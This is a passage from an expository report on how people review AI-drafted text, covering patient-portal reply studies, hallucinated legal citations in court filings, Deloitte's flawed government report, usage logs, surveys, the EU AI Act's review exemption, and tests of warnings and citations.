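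When the correct labels can't be looked up, researchers need a sample of items that people have labelled without seeing the model's suggestions. A random sample of 200 items would measure an agreement rate of 60% to within about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that a figure of 80% is misleading. The sample would give little information about rare labels, since a label that applies to 2% of items would appear only about four times.

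*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels short texts by characteristics of the speaker, had annotators record their own judgement on every item before seeing the model's. The model could still help afterwards. For example, it had identified that an Italian text meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, which the annotators had missed.

Labelling everything by hand first loses most of the time saving, so some researchers send people only the items on which the model reports low confidence. According to *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found in 2025 that models could replace 9% to 33% of manual labelling in software engineering this way without significantly changing agreement between annotators. But confidence isn't equally informative for every model. In Liu's study, Claude Opus 4.8's codes matched the human coders' 17% of the time when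 its confidence was lowest and 83% when it was highest. Gemini 3.5 Flash's codes matched them about equally often across most of its confidence range. Researchers can use an independent sample to test whether a model's confidence is informative for their task.

The charity could have volunteers label 100 of its 500 letters before they see the model's headings. If they put 25 of the 100 under "cleaning", the model's suggestions probably led to the 40% figure. But 25% could also be wrong, because the volunteers may have missed some cases without the model's help. To settle it, someone who knows how deposit disputes work would have to read the letters that the volunteers and the model labelled differently.

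## AI-drafted replies to patients

Many patients can now write to their doctor through a hospital's secure website, called a patient portal. In some hospitals, a language model drafts the reply, and a doctor or nurse reads, edits and sends it under their own name. The patient usually knows too little medicine to check the reply, so the sender's review is the only real safeguard. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025, making this the best-studied case of AI drafting for the public.

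### From the patient's message to the sent reply

Hospitals started using AI-drafted replies because doctors were falling behind on patient messages. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, note that portal messages rose by 157% during the Covid-19 pandemic and have stayed near that level.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how drafting worked at a large Dutch hospital in 2024. Software sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then drafted a reply using fixed instructions for that category, the patient's message and parts of the medical record, such as age, allergies and current medicines. The doctor saw the message and the draft, and chose to start from either the draft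 or a blank page. The hospital required her to review the draft before sending it, but this rule couldn't ensure that she checked it.

The system came from Epic, which sells medical-record software. All seven studies in Hu's review that took place in working clinics used Epic's tool with GPT-4.

Patients are unlikely to catch errors in AI-drafted replies that the doctor misses. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, patients couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written 76% of the messages. In another, lay readers were more satisfied with AI replies than with doctors' replies, but their satisfaction didn't reliably match clinicians' judgments of the replies' quality.

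### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

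In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two thirds of the errors in four AI-drafted replies to patients. Between 13 and 15 doctors missed each error. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, and one corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. So in roughly a quarter of cases, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in, as the housing volunteer did when she corrected the tenant's name and kept the deadline.

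Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% (15 doctors) called them safe to use. All but one of the doctors had sent a patient at least one reply containing an error, so this was true of at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe.

Nobody in the experiment wrote replies from scratch, so we can't tell how many doctors would have recognised the ketoacidosis unaided. The trial that gave AI-trained physicians in Pakistan wrong diagnostic advice also had no unaided group. Some of Biro's doctors may also have believed the outdated vaccination advice themselves. The experiment shows that doctors let most of these four errors through, but not that the drafts caused them to give worse advice.

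### How a draft changes the advice

An earlier experiment compared edited drafts with doctors' own writing (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of using a large language model*). In 2023, six cancer specialists in Boston answered invented patient messages themselves, then edited drafts by GPT-4, which is now a very old model. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160.

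The edited replies covered much the same content as the drafts and differed clearly from the replies doctors wrote without a draft. Doctors writing without a draft more often told patients to come in or said what they themselves would do next, while the drafts had more explanation and more advice on self-care. Agreement between doctors, corrected for chance, rose from 0.10 to 0.52 (where 1 is perfect) when they edited drafts, probably for the same reason that annotators agree more when they see the same suggested labels.

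Chen and colleagues in Boston read this as a sign of automation bias and anchoring. Doctors may also have welcomed the extra material, since a busy doctor who writes 34 words leaves out things she would have liked to say. But the drafts were weakest on the content they displaced. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctors saw a risk of severe harm, mostly because the draft misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was.

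*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI drafts made answers better or worse. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third could change the draft only by typing instructions to the model. Two other surgeons from the group then rated each answer without knowing how it had been produced.

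| | From scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratings, among 144 answers | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 | 51 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |

The surgeons who could edit directly left 76% of the drafts unchanged, almost the same share as the British writers who approved AI paragraphs about their own opinions. One surgeon accepted a draft that let patients wash their hair after a week, although he would have said two weeks, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Like the people who wrote about social media with a biased assistant, he seems to have considered only whether the sentence was acceptable. Another surgeon worried that, in the longer term, the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

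The answers that began as AI drafts were rated more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those the surgeons wrote themselves. The drafts did contain mistakes, including a claim that no needle enters the eye during cataract surgery and an instruction to fast for six hours when two would be enough. But the surgeons' own answers were so short that they had little room for warnings or exceptions.

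The task suited the model because the questions were common and did not concern a particular patient. The raters may also have preferred fuller answers. Biro's doctors had a harder task because the model had missed a necessary diagnosis in some of their drafts.

### When drafting reduces errors

Biro's doctors sent most of the errors they were given, while Sharma's surgeons did less harm with drafts than without. Both results are possible under a simple break-even rule. If doctors start every reply from a draft, and their editing adds no new mistakes, drafting makes replies more accurate only if

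draft error rate × share of errors missed < error rate of replies written from scratch

If 10% of drafts contained an error, then at the miss rates in Biro's experiment, 65% to 75%, between 6.5% and 7.5% of replies would go out wrong. A doctor who makes a mistake in 10% of the replies she writes herself would do better with the drafts, while one who makes a mistake in 5% would do worse. The 10% error rate for drafts is only an assumption, and nobody has measured how often doctors' own portal replies are wrong well enough to make this comparison with real figures.

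Sharma's study gives rough figures for both sides of the rule. If each harmful rating counts as one bad answer, 9.7% of the answers written from scratch were harmful, compared with 4.9% of the edited drafts. If those surgeons had missed errors as often as Biro's doctors did, the drafts could have been wrong 13% to 15% of the time before editing them led to more harmful answers than writing from scratch.

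People with less training may benefit from AI drafts even if they are poor at checking them. Someone who misses every error still benefits if the model is wrong less often than she is. This may have happened in Nigeria. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* reports that clinicians rated the replies of frontline health workers there as safer when GPT had helped to write them, though the raters agreed only moderately about safety.

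The rule gives a wrong date for washing hair the same weight as a missed ketoacidosis, but we can apply it to dangerous errors alone. If 7.1% of drafts carried a risk of severe harm, as the ratings in Boston suggest, and doctors missed 65% to 75% of those, about 5% of replies would carry that risk. Such drafts would be worth using only if more than about 5% of specialists' own replies were dangerous, which seems unlikely.

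The error rate in drafts and the share of errors doctors miss are also linked, because doctors probably check less carefully when drafts are usually right. If a better model cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, but doctors stopped checking and missed every error instead of 65% of them, the share of sent replies that are wrong would fall only from 6.5% to 5%.

### What doctors do with drafts in their own inboxes

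In real clinics, doctors usually don't start from the AI draft. Hu and colleagues found that average use in live pilots was no higher than 20%, and in one pilot doctors used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* also reports about 20%, based on more than 55,000 messages from 2023 and 2024.

The Dutch hospital is less of an exception than it looks. Its doctors started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only about a quarter of all the replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording. One draft advised a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending in a stool sample, and the doctor changed this to four. The Indian surgeon had faced almost the same choice and left the model's figure unchanged.

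Drafts didn't save the Dutch doctors time either. Those who kept much of the draft spent less time writing but more time reading before they began. They took 153 seconds in total, compared with 157 for a blank reply. NYU Tandon reports 7% faster responses. Doctors in several pilots said that drafts lightened their workload, and Hu and colleagues found stronger evidence that drafts make the work feel lighter than that they save time.

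*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors pick the better drafts, using 1,570 messages sent through Stanford's portal between October 2024 and January 2025. The 132 drafts that doctors used contained 36 errors, or 0.27 per draft, while the 1,438 they discarded contained 989, or 0.69 per draft.

Discarded drafts were more likely to leave part of the question unanswered, include another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name, all faults that a doctor can see at a glance. Some subtler faults were slightly more common in the drafts that doctors used. These drafts more often failed to direct a patient to more urgent care (by 1.1 percentage points) and more often departed from clinical guidelines (by 0.9). With only 132 used drafts, these differences amount to one or two drafts each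 and could easily be chance. They do fit what Biro found, since the drafts in the blood clot and ketoacidosis cases both failed to recognise an emergency.

Software counted these errors, using a language model to compare each draft with clinicians' replies to similar messages and flag what looked wrong. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, while the software found errors in 36. At least 21 of the 64 drafts that the software had passed therefore contained an error in the physician's view. The software also reported too many problems with clarity and too few with clinical reasoning, so it may well have undercounted the faults that doctors are most likely to overlook.

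The lower error rate among used drafts doesn't prove that doctors spotted the errors in the others, because doctors may be readier to use drafts for simple questions, which are easier for the model to answer well. Chen and colleagues at Stanford counted errors in the drafts, not in the replies doctors sent, so some of the 36 may never have reached a patient.

### How much doctors would need to change

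*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The researchers used 144,000 of them to train models to draft replies, and tested the drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. The hospital network doesn't allow these models to answer live messages, and doctors never had the chance to send any of the drafts. Dartmouth publicised the analysis in July 2026. Its *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* calls the work the first large study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but the portal did not use AI in this way.

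The study can therefore show how far a draft is from a clinician's reply, but not what clinicians do with it. Software matched the two texts sentence by sentence. The score is F1, which Schroeder and colleagues also used for labels. Here it combines the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains (recall) with the share of the draft that the clinician would keep (precision):

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

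The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what clinicians had written, but only 20% of its own text matched anything in their replies. It scored 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24. Clinicians differ a great deal in how they answer the same message, so the low scores don't show that the drafts were bad.

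On these figures, a doctor who wanted the reply to be exactly what she would have written would still have to do about three quarters of the work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when doctors change less than 30% of them. The surgeons in India changed fewer than a quarter of their drafts when they could edit directly, and the edited replies in Boston kept the drafts' content. Doctors who work from a draft evidently don't turn it into what they would have written themselves. Much of what they leave unchanged is probably harmless, since another competent doctor might have written it.

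More worryingly, the models asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts unless the researchers adapted them to the task, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. These were small models that a hospital could run itself. One training method raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms to 29%.

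Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft said the medicine might require her to adjust her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Someone editing that draft would have found a complete, polite answer with nothing to correct, and would have had to think of the pregnancy question without any prompt from the draft.

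### Why simulations and live records disagree

Doctors look careless in Biro's experiment but selective in the live records from Stanford, mainly because the studies measure different steps. Biro and colleagues gave doctors a draft for every message and recorded which errors remained in their replies. The Stanford records cover an earlier step, when doctors decide whether to use the draft at all. They rejected the draft 92% of the time, which also discarded any errors it contained.

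For 1,000 messages, again assuming that 10% of drafts are wrong, doctors who edit every draft and miss errors at Biro's rates would send 65 to 75 faulty replies. Doctors who use drafts as rarely as Stanford's did would work from 84 drafts and send about six faulty replies, or two or three if they also avoid bad drafts to the extent that the error counts suggest. These lower figures exclude mistakes in the replies doctors write themselves.

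The doctors in Biro's simulation also had to catch mistakes that were easy to overlook, while many of the live drafts were visibly incomplete or addressed the wrong person. A doctor writing to her own patient may remember the case and is responsible for what happens next. Nobody could be harmed in the simulation, so the doctors had less reason to be careful.

Doctors' rejection of AI drafts protects patients only as long as doctors find the drafts poor, and the drafts are improving. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages that required clinical judgement, most or all of them from early 2026. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while those from two systems that the hospital ran itself averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The hospital's systems looked up relevant details in the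 patient's records before GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reply. The clinicians thought that about 70% of the hospital's drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's.

The clinicians judged drafts that nobody sent, and Cao and colleagues didn't establish that the replies were safe. The clinicians agreed less about whether a draft was correct than about its completeness or empathy, so a draft that one of them would have sent unchanged might have seemed wrong to another.

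If doctors did send 70% of such drafts unedited, more of the model's errors would reach patients, even if the drafts were much more accurate. If 2% of the drafts contained an error, 1,000 messages would lead to 14 faulty replies from drafts, compared with two or three at Stanford's rate of use. But those 700 drafts would also replace replies that doctors now write themselves. If doctors make mistakes in 5% of those, this would eliminate 35 faulty replies.

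## Checking outside experiments: published errors, usage records and surveys

Hospitals can study how doctors handle AI-written drafts because the portal software keeps both the draft and the reply. When a lawyer or a consultant uses a chatbot, usually nobody keeps such a record, and much of what we know about their checking comes from cases where it failed publicly.

### A court brief that passed through two law firms

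In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an American insurance lawsuit, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates both represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a ten-page brief. He sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who put its legal research into the brief. They didn't know that the outline came from AI, and they didn't ask. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to oversee part of the case, wrote in his sanctions order (C.D. Cal. 2025) that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research before filing.

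Nine of the 27 citations were flawed, according to Today's General Counsel's *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (2025). At least two named cases that don't exist, and others misquoted real ones. After learning of errors in the brief, the lawyers filed a revised version that still contained several false citations. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) recounts that Wilner himself at first believed the citations were real and almost put them into a ruling, but discovered the problem when he tried to look up the cases. He called the affair "a collective debacle", according to the ABA Journal. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, struck out the brief and barred further evidence-gathering on the issue it dealt with, but didn't punish any individual.

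Lack of knowledge can't explain this failure, because any of the lawyers could have looked up a case in a minute or two and understood what they found. Deference and anchoring don't explain it well either, because these lawyers seem not to have weighed the citations at all. The lawyers at K&L Gates had received the research from another lawyer and probably assumed that he had checked it.

Training and formal review don't always prevent such errors. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion containing invented citations. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the firm's lawyers have to complete two training modules, which cover the risk of invented cases, before they can use AI tools. The firm also has a separate procedure for reviewing citations, but Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell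 apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that this review missed the errors and the opposing lawyers found them.

### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use an AI tool to analyse computer code. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said its staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the report's citations from a list of sources. One of the tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old models.

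Formatting footnotes looks like clerical work, so a reviewer would hardly expect it to introduce citations to books that don't exist. Deloitte had trained its staff to compare AI output with the source material, and it told the Department of Finance that its staff had reviewed this output. The review "corrected some errors", but "not all were identified".

The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also looked at the footnotes. Emails it released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults three days before the date on the final report. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. Anyone who clicks a broken link can see that it fails, but a footnote that cites an invented book without a link looks like any other. The official described the faults as formatting issues, so checking the content may have been someone else's job.

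The invented sources came to light because a reader happened to know the field. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, saw that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her expertise. A lay reader would have seen a plausible title by a real professor, but Rudge said he knew at once that something was wrong, in an interview quoted by Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*.

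Rudge alerted journalists, and on 22 August Deloitte proposed a public statement that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Five days later the department forwarded further errors that a journalist had raised. Deloitte's report quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. The department checked each reference and marked dozens for review. Some had only a wrong year or a misspelt name, while others cited papers that nobody could find.

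Deloitte then looked for real sources to replace the invented ones. Six footnotes had cited different pages of a non-existent book by Crawford, and Deloitte proposed to replace all six citations with one chapter she had co-written. It also proposed to replace an invented article by Carolyn Adams about welfare and behaviour with a real article by her about the office of Australia's information commissioner. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported that the corrected version contained new citation errors and that two academics questioned whether it cited their work for any relevant reason. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published another corrected version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

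Someone anchored on a draft might revise it this way, keeping the claims and finding sources to fit them. But a firm protecting its reputation would also have a reason to keep its text. Deloitte said throughout that the errors didn't affect its findings, which is possible, since the review also relied on interviews and an analysis of the system's code.

In a letter of 8 September, which it has released, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587, and complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte repaid the money, out of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which fits poorly with its earlier assurance that staff had reviewed the AI's output. An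 outsider can't tell whether the reviewers read the footnotes carefully and were fooled or barely read them.

KPMG, another large consultancy, has published errors like Deloitte's, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026).

### More than 2,300 court decisions, but no rate

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most of the people responsible had no lawyer. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) downloaded the database on 12 October and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%. The share had been about the same in June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling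 Hallucinations* (2026) put it at 60%. It was higher in Canada, where Law360 Canada reports that 87 of 111 decisions up to March 2026, or 78%, involved people without lawyers.

These shares don't show that lay users check less than lawyers do. We would also need to know how many filings each group drafted with AI and how many of those drafts contained invented cases. People without lawyers may also find checking harder, because they may not know where to look up a case or how to read one.

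The total is no better as a measure of checking. Charlotin includes a case only if a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and normally only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. The database therefore omits false citations that a lawyer found and deleted from a draft, as well as those that the lawyer, the opponent and the judge all missed.

The total number of court documents with invented cases does not show how well people check AI drafts. As a hypothetical example, suppose people file 100,000 AI-drafted documents, 5% of the drafts contain an invented case, and the people filing them catch 90% of these before filing. Courts then receive 500 documents with invented cases. They would also receive 500 if people filed only 10,000 AI-drafted documents, at the same error rate, and never checked any of them.

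KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed this year in two California counties. If AI use is anywhere near that common elsewhere, a few hundred decisions per quarter is a small number. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

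The number has also been falling. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. People may also be checking more, or judges may have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem. Errors may also be getting harder to spot, because a simple search exposes an invented case, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. If misused real cases are replacing invented ones, the count could fall while people miss a larger share of the errors.

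### What people click and type

Usage records include the occasions when nothing went wrong, so they can provide rates. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it.

| | Search page with AI summary | Search page without |
|---|---|---|
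| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source link inside the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Oumi's test found that 85% of Google's summaries were accurate in October 2025. If the other 15% were wrong and people opened a cited source for only 1% of summaries, they checked at most one wrong summary in fifteen against its own sources, even if they opened sources only for wrong summaries. This estimate is rough because Oumi chose its own searches and ran them seven months after the clicks were recorded.

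People who don't click aren't always over-relying on the summary. Someone who wants to know the year a film came out loses little by trusting it, and people can also check a claim by running another search. Pew also didn't assign the summaries at random. Google showed them more often for long searches and for questions, where people may be satisfied with an immediate answer. The difference between 8% and 15% may therefore overstate how much the summaries discourage clicking. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, so it is better evidence that people rarely open the sources.

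Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for checking inside conversations for its *AI Fluency Index* (2026), using software to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Users questioned the model's reasoning in about 16% of them and checked facts in about 9%. In most conversations they asked for changes or built on an earlier reply, so they engaged with the text without often doubting it.

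About one conversation in eight produced a finished-looking object, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In those conversations users gave clearer, more detailed instructions about their goal, the format they wanted and the examples to follow. But they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice that the model lacked relevant information.

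This fits the idea that polished text discourages doubt, but Anthropic didn't randomly assign people to receive a document or a plain reply. Users can test a program by running it, or read a report carefully after closing the chat, and neither check would appear in the conversation. If the housing volunteer copied her letter into an email and then looked up the regulation on a government website, Anthropic's method would count her as not having checked. The true rate of fact-checking is probably above 9%, though nobody knows by how much. Checks outside the chat may also be more common for documents than for casual questions, which could account for the whole difference.

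### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can cover checks that users make outside the chat. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reports one such survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks they had used it for and reported thinking critically in about 59% of them. They reported it less often when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more often when they were confident in their own ability to do it.

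These ratings don't establish that trust in AI makes people careless. Participants may have been confident in the AI because the task was easy or because it had done similar tasks well, and in either case less scrutiny was reasonable. They also rated both their own confidence and their own thinking, so someone who remembers a task as having gone smoothly may also remember high confidence and little effort. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants seemed to confuse having less work to do with having thought less critically.

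Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked about checking directly in a much larger survey, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. People have little reason to invent such admissions, so unchecked use is probably at least this widespread. But the 66% is a share of employees, not of pieces of work, and it includes people who skipped checking once as well as people who never check.

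Answers to such questions also depend on what people count as checking. The volunteer who corrected the letter could honestly say that she had evaluated it, though she never looked up the regulation. Deloitte made a similar claim to a government department about its footnotes. People also can't report an influence they haven't noticed, and many participants in the shopping and writing experiments hadn't noticed any.

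The surveys probably overstate how often people check facts against a source, while the chat logs don't include checking done elsewhere. The estimates range widely, from about 9% of conversations to about 59% of work tasks, and these figures describe different activities. To narrow the range, researchers would need to track the same people's chats, browsing and finished documents together. The hospital studies come closest to doing this.

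### The exemption for reviewed text in the EU's AI Act

Some laws nevertheless treat human review as a safeguard. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to disclose their use of AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". An organisation is exempt if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. There is also a narrow exception for law enforcement.

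Suppose the housing charity were based in the EU. It wouldn't have to disclose that AI drafted the letter about the deposit, because it sends the letter privately. If it published an AI-drafted guide to tenants' rights on its website, the duty would probably apply. But the charity could have the volunteer read the guide first and accept responsibility for publishing it. The article doesn't require her to know housing law, look anything up or record what she did. A regulator or a court might decide that correcting the spelling isn't a real review, but the wording leaves that decision to them.

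There are good reasons for an exemption. If a newspaper's legal correspondent rewrites a model's draft and verifies every claim, an "AI-generated" label would make readers doubt the article for no reason. If publishers had to label every text that involved any use of AI, readers would probably stop noticing the labels. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to have somebody read the text before publishing it.

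The value of that reading depends on who does it and what they look up. Doctors in a simulation missed two thirds of the errors in draft messages to patients, even though they were reviewing text in their own field. The lawyers in *Lacey* and the staff at Deloitte could have found most of the invented sources with a search. A lay reviewer would be less likely than any of them to catch an error in a subtler claim. An exempt text has therefore not necessarily been verified.

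Editorial responsibility is the more useful half of the exemption because it settles who answers for mistakes. The law firms paid for the errors in their brief and Deloitte returned part of its fee, but only after someone noticed the errors. Responsibility therefore works best for errors that some reader can recognise. Rudge could tell that a book attributed to a colleague was invented, but a tenant who reads in the charity's guide that she has 14 days to complain, when she has 30, may give up on day 15.

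Requiring everyone to disclose their use of AI wouldn't fully solve this either. When Deloitte reissued its report, it added a note on its use of AI. Deloitte told the employment department in a letter that the note covered the tool staff had used, with permission, to analyse computer code. The note didn't cover the tools that had produced the false footnotes, so a reader who used it to decide what to check would have checked the code analysis instead of the footnotes.

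## Tests of warnings, sources and other remedies

Many chatbots warn users that they can make mistakes, and some link to their sources. Researchers have tested whether these measures help people rely on a model only when it is right.

A remedy should make people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones, which is difficult because right answers are usually far more common. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a remedy cuts acceptance of wrong answers by 18 percentage points and acceptance of right answers by 2. Because the model gives nine right answers for every wrong one, people on average reject as many extra right answers as wrong ones. They are probably worse off, because they don't necessarily find the right answer when they reject a wrong one.

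### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial of the usual notice in which 186 medical students read three written cases, each with symptoms that fitted two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then change their answer. Some also saw a prominent notice saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

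The notice had little chance to work, because students rarely took the advice even without it. They had also committed to an answer first, which tends to make people give advice less weight. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The symptoms also fitted both diagnoses, so switching wasn't clearly a mistake.

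Kıyak and colleagues conclude that students gave the advice too little weight, 0.15 compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier research. But the students were choosing between two diagnoses, so they could only switch to the advised one or not, and 0.15 is the share who switched. This makes it hard to compare with results from numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way towards the advice.

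Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer and two other changes to advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from an American law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw good or bad advice, and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer with the advice, another saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and a third got advice that implied an answer without stating it.

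These measures reduced over-reliance, but generally also made people use good advice less. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell when to rely on the model, and only on the logic questions. That may be because people can reread an argument to look for a flaw, while doubting an estimate of 856 jellybeans doesn't help them find the right number. The implied answers made people better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but took much longer to work through.

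Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two scepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it or took it seriously but didn't know what to do next.

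General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one experiment it covers, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. Warnings about biased writing assistants also failed to stop people's opinions from shifting. If the housing volunteer reads that AI can make mistakes, she still doesn't know whether to doubt the sum, the deadline or the regulation.

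Notices may also do little to protect the organisation from liability. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Citations that few people open

A link gives the reader somewhere to check, but people may also take its presence as a sign that the answer is reliable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. In March 2024, 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website, which returned up to three sentences from ChatGPT with zero, one or five citations. The researchers found the cited pages afterwards by searching Google for the text of the answer, so the model hadn't used them. For some participants, they substituted links from other people's questions,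 so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about sales software.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even irrelevant citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

People could identify an irrelevant citation by holding the mouse over its number to see the web address. They held the mouse over citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, about 10%. Answers with irrelevant citations that people had checked scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. People who checked also gave lower ratings in general, though they may have checked because they already had doubts. The address doesn't show whether a page supports the claim, and even people who checked it may not have read the page.

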